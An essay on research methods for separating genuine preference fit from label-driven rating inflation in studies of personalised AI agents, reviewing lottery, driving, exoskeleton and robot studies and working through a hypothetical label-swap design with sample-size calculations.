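A study can compare people's confidence in an agent with the agent's accuracy if it measures both. Participants in Ellis and Huang's study made 13 choices between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI. They then decided whether an agent that saw their choices or one that read their instructions should choose new lotteries for them. Their bonus could depend on this decision, so they had a reason to think about it, but they hadn't seen either agent make a choice.

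On average, the agent that saw participants' choices predicted 74% of their decisions and the agent given their instructions predicted 71%, but the results differed greatly between people. The agent that saw their choices was more accurate for 46% of participants and the agent given their instructions for 28%, while the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, 56% of participants had picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.133).

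Most participants (82%) picked the agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they weren't choosing at random. Those who picked the agent given their instructions believed it was more accurate, when on average it was less accurate. Those who picked the agent given their choices were right on average about which was better, but greatly overestimated its lead.

Still, the 56% probably understates how much people knew, because 13 new lotteries are too few to show which agent is really better for one person. The two agents gave different answers to 25% of the questions, or about three in 13. Suppose that for one participant, the agent with their choices is right in 60% of such disagreements. If there are exactly three, the probability that it wins at least two is

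0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65

A participant who knew exactly which agent suited them better would therefore appear to have picked the wrong one about a third of the time. A longer test would measure more accurately what participants know.

Ellis and Huang also found why participants' written instructions did worse. When Claude, the language model behind both agents, wrote instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, an agent following those instructions predicted 73% of later decisions, about as many as the agent that saw the choices themselves. Words could therefore convey the preferences well enough, but participants struggled to find the right ones. Two of a participant's choices on informative questions were as useful as all of their written instructions. A participant can thus believe that their instructions describe them well and give a high rating to an agent that follows them,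 even though a few observed choices would have worked equally well.

Most kinds of inflation don't affect these accuracy figures. Participants didn't know that their later choices would test the agents, so they had no reason to match the agents' choices. They may still have tried to be consistent with what they had written. The lotteries also had real prizes.

The agent that saw a participant's own 13 choices beat the agent with no personal information by nine points, but these figures don't isolate the effect of fitting the agent to that person. Some of the lead might come from learning how people in general choose between lotteries, which the agent could have learned just as well from a stranger's 13 choices.

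### Cars, exoskeletons and a search robot

Studies of physical systems are mostly older and smaller, but one comes close to separating the effect of an agent being fitted to its judge from the effect of the judge believing that it is. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, recorded how people drove in a simulator. The participants later rode in simulated self-driving cars with different driving styles, including their own, and judged them without knowing which was which.

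Participants tended to prefer a more cautious driving style than their own. They also tended to prefer the style they thought was their own, although their real style was usually more aggressive. Labels can't explain this, since there were none. But as with the chatbots, people may have assumed the car they liked must be the one that drove like them. Most people would probably rather think of themselves as careful drivers than reckless ones, which would make this mistake easier to make.

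The result also shows that people do not always want an agent that copies them faithfully. A driver who brakes late knows when the car will stop, but a passenger does not. An agent could therefore predict a person's driving perfectly and still get a low rating when that person rides as a passenger. Held-out choices are a good test of fit only if they concern what the agent will do for the person.

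If a manufacturer told buyers "this car has learned to drive like you", some might rate an aggressive car higher than they would without the label. Others might notice that it brakes later than they think they do, and conclude that it had learned badly. Researchers could find out which happens more often by putting true and false labels on the same cars in a simulator.

People wearing an exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the legs, can't demonstrate the gait they want by walking as usual, because the machine does much of the walking. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2020) had wearers try pairs of gaits and say which they preferred. An algorithm used the answers to choose which gaits to try next and to work out which one the wearer would like best. A few volunteers without disabilities tested the method.

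In such studies, researchers can add validation trials, in which the wearer compares the predicted favourite with other gaits after the search. If the wearer doesn't know which gait the algorithm picked, a preference for it can't come from a label or from politeness towards the engineers. Self-consistency is harder to exclude, since the wearer may recognise a gait they approved of a few minutes earlier. The preference may also reflect general quality, since some gaits are probably more comfortable for nearly everyone, and the algorithm would find those even if wearers' tastes were identical. The most informative comparison would be with another wearer's favourite, provided that gait is safe for both wearers.

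Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, came closer to a sham control. In two experiments at the University of Michigan with 54 participants in total, a person searched a simulated town for threats with a robot that made recommendations. One version of the robot assumed the person shared its goals. Another learned the person's priorities from their decisions and adopted them. A third learned them too, but used them only to predict the person's behavior and their trust in it, and kept pursuing its own priorities.

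Comparing the second and third versions is useful because both learn about the person, but only one acts on what it learns. Participants also never wrote down their priorities, since the robot inferred them during the mission, so they had no specification to defend and did no extra work to produce one.

In the first experiment, the robot started with a good estimate of what people typically want, and adopting the person's priorities brought no clear benefit in trust or performance. In the second, it started without one. Adopting the person's priorities then increased trust and made people think the team had performed better, although by objective measures it performed about the same.

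Participants' higher opinion of the team's performance could be inflated, but it could also reflect fit, meaning that they judged the mission by their own priorities. Someone who cares more about speed than safety has good reason to think a faster, riskier search went better, even if an objective score that weighs the two differently shows no improvement.

The difference between the two experiments resembles the pattern in PRISM-X, where individual tuning also added little to a system that had already learned what people generally like.

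## A worked study: splitting the gap and choosing the sample size

In the invented study, personal agents averaged 5.8 and the generic agent 4.9. To find out what caused the 0.9-point gap, researchers could run a new study that replaces the generic agent with a stranger's agent and gives half the participants false labels. Suppose correctly labelled strangers' agents also average 4.9.

### From recruitment to debriefing

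The researchers recruit 300 people online and ask them to consent to some details staying hidden until the end. In the first session, everyone spends 20 minutes writing a page on how they want an assistant to answer. They then choose between two possible answers to each of 20 requests, and repeat five of those choices later in the session. The researchers hold out all of these choices when building the agents, and use the repeats to measure how often people make the same choice twice.

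A script removes names and personal details from each page and builds every agent with the same model and settings. It then assigns each person their own agent and a randomly chosen stranger's. Both agents answer the same eight requests, half of them on topics that neither specification mentions.

The researchers check all the answers before participants see them, because one failed answer can distort the ratings of other agents too. Kirk and colleagues found that when a model in PRISM-X opened with an error message, participants rated each of the other models 1.69 points higher. That is more than the 1.46 points by which people's own model was rated above the pooled one. Using prepared answers prevents this, but it means participants can't ask follow-up questions.

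A week later, a computer randomly gives each participant either true or swapped labels. One agent is labeled "built from your answers" and the other "built from another participant's answers". Participants read all eight answers from one agent, rate from 1 to 7 how well it matches their preferences, and only then learn that there is a second agent to rate. They enter the ratings on a form that the people who built the agents never see. The agents appear in random order because participants in PRISM-X gave first place to the model in the last of four positions 28.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

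After both ratings, the researchers ask participants whether each label seemed correct, with "don't know" as an option, and what made them think so. They then debrief everyone and let them withdraw their data. Paying 300 people for 75 minutes each costs £4,500 at £12 an hour, the rate Kirk and colleagues paid.

### Reading the four averages

Suppose the ratings come out like this:

| | Labelled "yours" | Labelled "someone else's" |
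|---|---|---|
| Own agent | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Stranger's agent | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Under either label, people rate their own agent 0.4 points above the stranger's. The label "yours" adds 0.5 points to either agent. So

average fit effect = ½[(5.8 − 5.4) + (5.3 − 4.9)] = 0.4

average label effect = ½[(5.8 − 5.3) + (5.4 − 4.9)] = 0.5

and together they make up the open-label gap of 0.9. More than half of what looked like a good match came from the label.

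Participants with swapped labels rated the stranger's agent 0.1 points above their own (5.4 against 5.3). This happens whenever the label effect is larger than the fit effect. With 300 people, however, the margin of error is about 0.17 points for each average effect and about 0.24 for the gap in the swapped group. The researchers could be confident that both effects exist, but not that the label effect is larger.

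Suppose the other averages stay the same but the stranger's agent now averages 4.9 under both labels, so that calling it "yours" does not raise its rating. The open-label gap is still 0.9, but the average fit effect is now 0.65 and the average label effect is 0.25. Neither average shows that the label added half a point to ratings of people's own agents and nothing to ratings of strangers' agents.

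How much of the gap counts as a real match depends on what the agent is for. People who don't know whose agent they are using would still prefer their own by about 0.4 points. A company whose customers always know they are using their own agent could reasonably care about the full 0.9, since here, unlike in the original version of the numbers, it could not get the extra half point by putting the label on the wrong agent.

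### How many people to recruit

Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, meaning that if the effect is real, they would find it statistically significant in four studies out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, the true effect then has to be 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimate. The 2.8 is the significance threshold of 1.96 plus another 0.84 to reach 80%. If each participant rates one agent under one label, and the label effect is *d* standard deviations,

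people per label group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)²

| Label effect | In points, if the SD is 1.2 | People per label group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 0.60 | 63 |
| 0.2 SD | 0.24 | 392 |
| 0.13 SD | 0.16 | 928 |

The two smaller effects are about the size that explicit hints produced in the experiments on demand characteristics. Detecting the example's label effect of 0.5 points (0.42 SD) requires about 90 people per group.

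With 20 people per group, a common size in studies of robots and assistive devices, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 SD (1.06 points) or larger, which is more than the whole gap they want to explain. They would detect the 0.5-point label effect only about a quarter of the time. When they did, they would overstate it, because with groups this small an estimate has to reach about 0.74 points to be significant.

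A pilot study is not a reliable way to choose *d*. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) illustrates this with studies of whether older adults know more words than younger ones. Overall they do, but studies of about 20 people gave results from 1.5 SD in favour of the young to 2.5 SD in favour of the old. It is safer to decide on the smallest effect that would change the conclusion and recruit enough people to detect it.

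### What rating both agents saves

In the protocol above, everyone rates two agents, one labelled "yours" and one labelled "someone else's". Comparing each person's two ratings cancels out general generosity, so the study needs fewer people. Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives the saving as

total people, each rating both = total people, each rating one × (1 − *ρ*) ÷ 2

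where *ρ* is the correlation between a person's two ratings. The division by two is there because each person supplies two ratings instead of one.

In PRISM-X, after adjusting for model, topic and errors, differences between people accounted for 144 of the 620 remaining units of variance in the ratings, which implies a correlation of about 0.23 between two ratings by the same person. With that correlation, researchers need 38.5% as many people. Detecting an average label effect of 0.2 SD takes about 300 people instead of 784, which is the basis for the size of the study above. Detecting an effect of 0.13 SD takes about 715 instead of 1,856.

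Having each participant rate both agents reduces the required sample size less if participants exaggerate the contrast between the agents. Brysbaert reports an experiment on emotional pictures in which people who rated the pleasant ones highest also rated the unpleasant ones lowest (r = −0.85). If some participants react to the labels this way, praising "yours" and marking down "someone else's", the reduction almost disappears.

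Seeing both labels also makes the hypothesis easier to guess. De Quidt and colleagues note that many economists prefer separate groups partly for this reason, even though separate groups need more participants. The danger may be smaller than they fear. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found that measuring people's answers more than once made survey experiments much more precise without biasing the results. But Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw, in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, point out that many researchers had changed their designs based on that one study. The 2021 surveys also didn't ask anyone to compare something of their own with a stranger's.

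Participants give their first rating before they know about the second agent, so the first ratings alone can be compared between two groups of 150. Those groups are large enough to detect a label effect of about 0.39 points. If the effect is much smaller in the first ratings than in the full data, seeing both labels probably enlarged it.

### Why the difference between label effects needs more people

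To tell the two versions of the example apart, researchers have to show that the label's effect on people's own agents differs from its effect on strangers' agents. Statisticians call this difference an *interaction*. It is often small, and its estimate combines the errors from all four averages.

Gelman (2023) assumes, in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, that the interaction is half as large as the average effect. If each person gives one rating, the interaction also has twice the standard error, so the ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need 4², or 16, times as many people to detect the interaction as reliably as the average effect. If the effect is instead present in one group and absent in the other, the interaction is twice the average effect, and both need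 the same sample size.

The statistics blog Data Colada instead uses a study of the effect in only one condition as its baseline. If 100 people were enough to detect the effect there, researchers need 400 to show that it disappears in another condition, and 800 to show that it shrinks by 70%.

Rating both agents helps less here. No participant sees the same agent under both labels, so researchers have to compare the *sum* of the two ratings between the groups. Differences in how generously people rate everything then no longer cancel out. In the changed example, the sums are 5.8 + 4.9 = 10.7 with true labels and 5.3 + 4.9 = 10.2 with swapped ones. Detecting that half-point difference takes about 445 people. With 300, researchers would miss it more than a third of the time, so a non-significant interaction would not show that the label works equally on both agents.

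If they mainly want to know how the label affects people's ratings of their own agents, they can compare just those ratings between the two groups, which takes about 90 people per group. Subtracting each person's rating of the stranger's agent first would make the comparison less precise unless the two ratings correlate above 0.5, as another Data Colada post notes for comparisons of this kind.

### Putting a bound on demand

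The label effect of 0.5 points could still be politeness. To check, the researchers can add one more round before the debriefing. Participants read a new answer from each agent, with the same labels as before, and rate both agents again. Half of them first read that the researchers expect "participants who are shown these instructions" to rate the agent labelled "yours" higher than they normally would, and the other half read "lower". De Quidt and colleagues chose this wording partly to avoid deception, since the researchers do expect each group's ratings to move in the direction its instructions state.

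Suppose the label effect is 0.6 points after "higher" and 0.4 after "lower". If the sentences are stronger than the cues already in the study, the label effect without any wish to please lies between those values. The wish to please then explains at most 0.1 of the original 0.5 points, and expectation, effort justification or self-consistency must explain the rest.

That result ignores sampling error. Each of the two estimates comes from only 150 people and has a margin of about 0.24 points, so the range that allows for both chance and demand runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. De Quidt and colleagues recommend reporting a combined range of this kind. Here it would show that politeness can't explain the whole label effect, though politeness could still be important. If participants have met the builders, the researchers should use the stronger "do us a favor" request, which will probably widen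 the range.

### A version for a small laboratory

If a team that fits exoskeletons has time for only 40 participants, it should drop the labels so that all 40 contribute to a single comparison. Each participant would blindly compare their own agent with a stranger's, provided both are safe for them. The team should also test both agents on held-out choices.

With one overall rating per agent, 40 people are enough to detect a fit effect of about 0.66 points, but detecting an effect of 0.4 points would take 109. The team can detect smaller effects with the same number of people by having participants rate each test case separately and averaging the ratings. A statistics note from CISA (2026), a research centre at the University of Geneva, shows that averaging helps most when a person's repeated ratings correlate weakly, because each one then adds new information.

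The gain has a limit, because people really do differ in how well their agents suit them. Suppose the true fit varies between people with an SD of 0.5 points, and the remaining variance in a person's gap on one test case is 1.97. With *k* cases,

variance of a person's average gap = 0.5² + 1.97 ÷ *k*

people needed to detect 0.4 points = 2.8² × variance ÷ 0.4²

The team would need 109 people with one case, about 36 with four, and about 24 with eight. Even with unlimited cases, it would need 12. The calculation assumes that errors on different cases are independent, so using eight variations on the same request would reduce the required sample size much less.

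Held-out choices are also efficient, since 40 people with 20 choices each provide 800 tests. If the two agents predict different answers a quarter of the time, the smallest lead the team can detect is about 5 percentage points, or somewhat larger if the lead varies a lot from person to person.

This version doesn't measure how much a label would have inflated the ratings. It also can't separate fit from preferences that the questionnaire created, or from the effect of participants recognising their own agents. Splitting the 40 people into labelled and unlabelled groups would not help, because groups of 20 are too small.

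A null result would also be only weak evidence against a small effect of fit. Detecting a lead as small as the one people's own models had over the pooled model in PRISM-X would take about 875 people with four conversations each. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people, so even their study had only about a 60% chance of detecting a lead of that size.

### What a paper should report

Readers can judge the inflation in a study if the paper gives them:

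- the exact labels, instructions and rating question, and who was present when participants answered
- how long participants spent on the specification, how they were paid, and how much time passed before they rated the agent
- how the researchers built and chose the comparison agent, and how the agents' answers differed in length and layout
- the average rating and SD for every combination of agent and label, and the correlation between each person's ratings
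- participants' guesses about whose agent was whose, including "don't know", separately for each agent
- accuracy on held-out choices for the person's own agent, a stranger's and a model without personal information, next to how often participants repeated their own choices
- the smallest effect that the sample could reliably detect, and which analyses the researchers had planned in advance.

Readers can use the correlation to convert between the two ways of expressing an effect in SD. In an example by Brysbaert, a 17-millisecond difference in reaction time is 0.31 SD when divided by the SD of people's scores and 0.96 SD when divided by the SD of their within-person differences.

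### Rereading an open-label result

Most published studies of personal agents lack these controls, but readers can still estimate how much inflation would explain the result. In the invented study, the gap of 0.9 points is 0.75 SD. This is well above the average effect of telling people a hypothesis (0.21 SD), somewhat above the bias in the unblinded trials that mostly tested acupuncture (0.56 SD), and close to the effect of labeling identical hearing aids "new" (0.7 SD). Inflation alone could therefore explain the gap, but only if it were about as large as the largest effects in comparable experiments. If the comparison agent was generic, the personal agent's better general quality could also explain part of the gap, so less inflation would be needed.

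The comparison figures come from other fields, so readers should give most weight to those measured under conditions like those of the study they are judging.

The original researchers can often learn more from data they already have. Without inviting anyone back, they can build agents from strangers' specifications and test them on any choices they kept out of training. They can also check whether the gap is larger for people with unusual preferences. A generic agent already suits someone who wants what most people want, so fit should add little for that person, but a flattering label should affect them as much as anyone else. If the third of participants with the most ordinary specifications still rate their own agent 0.7 points above the generic one, most of the 0.9-point gap probably doesn't come from fit. This check is rough, because people with unusual tastes may also write longer specifications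 and feel prouder of the result. Like a test for an interaction, it also needs a large sample because it compares gaps between subgroups.
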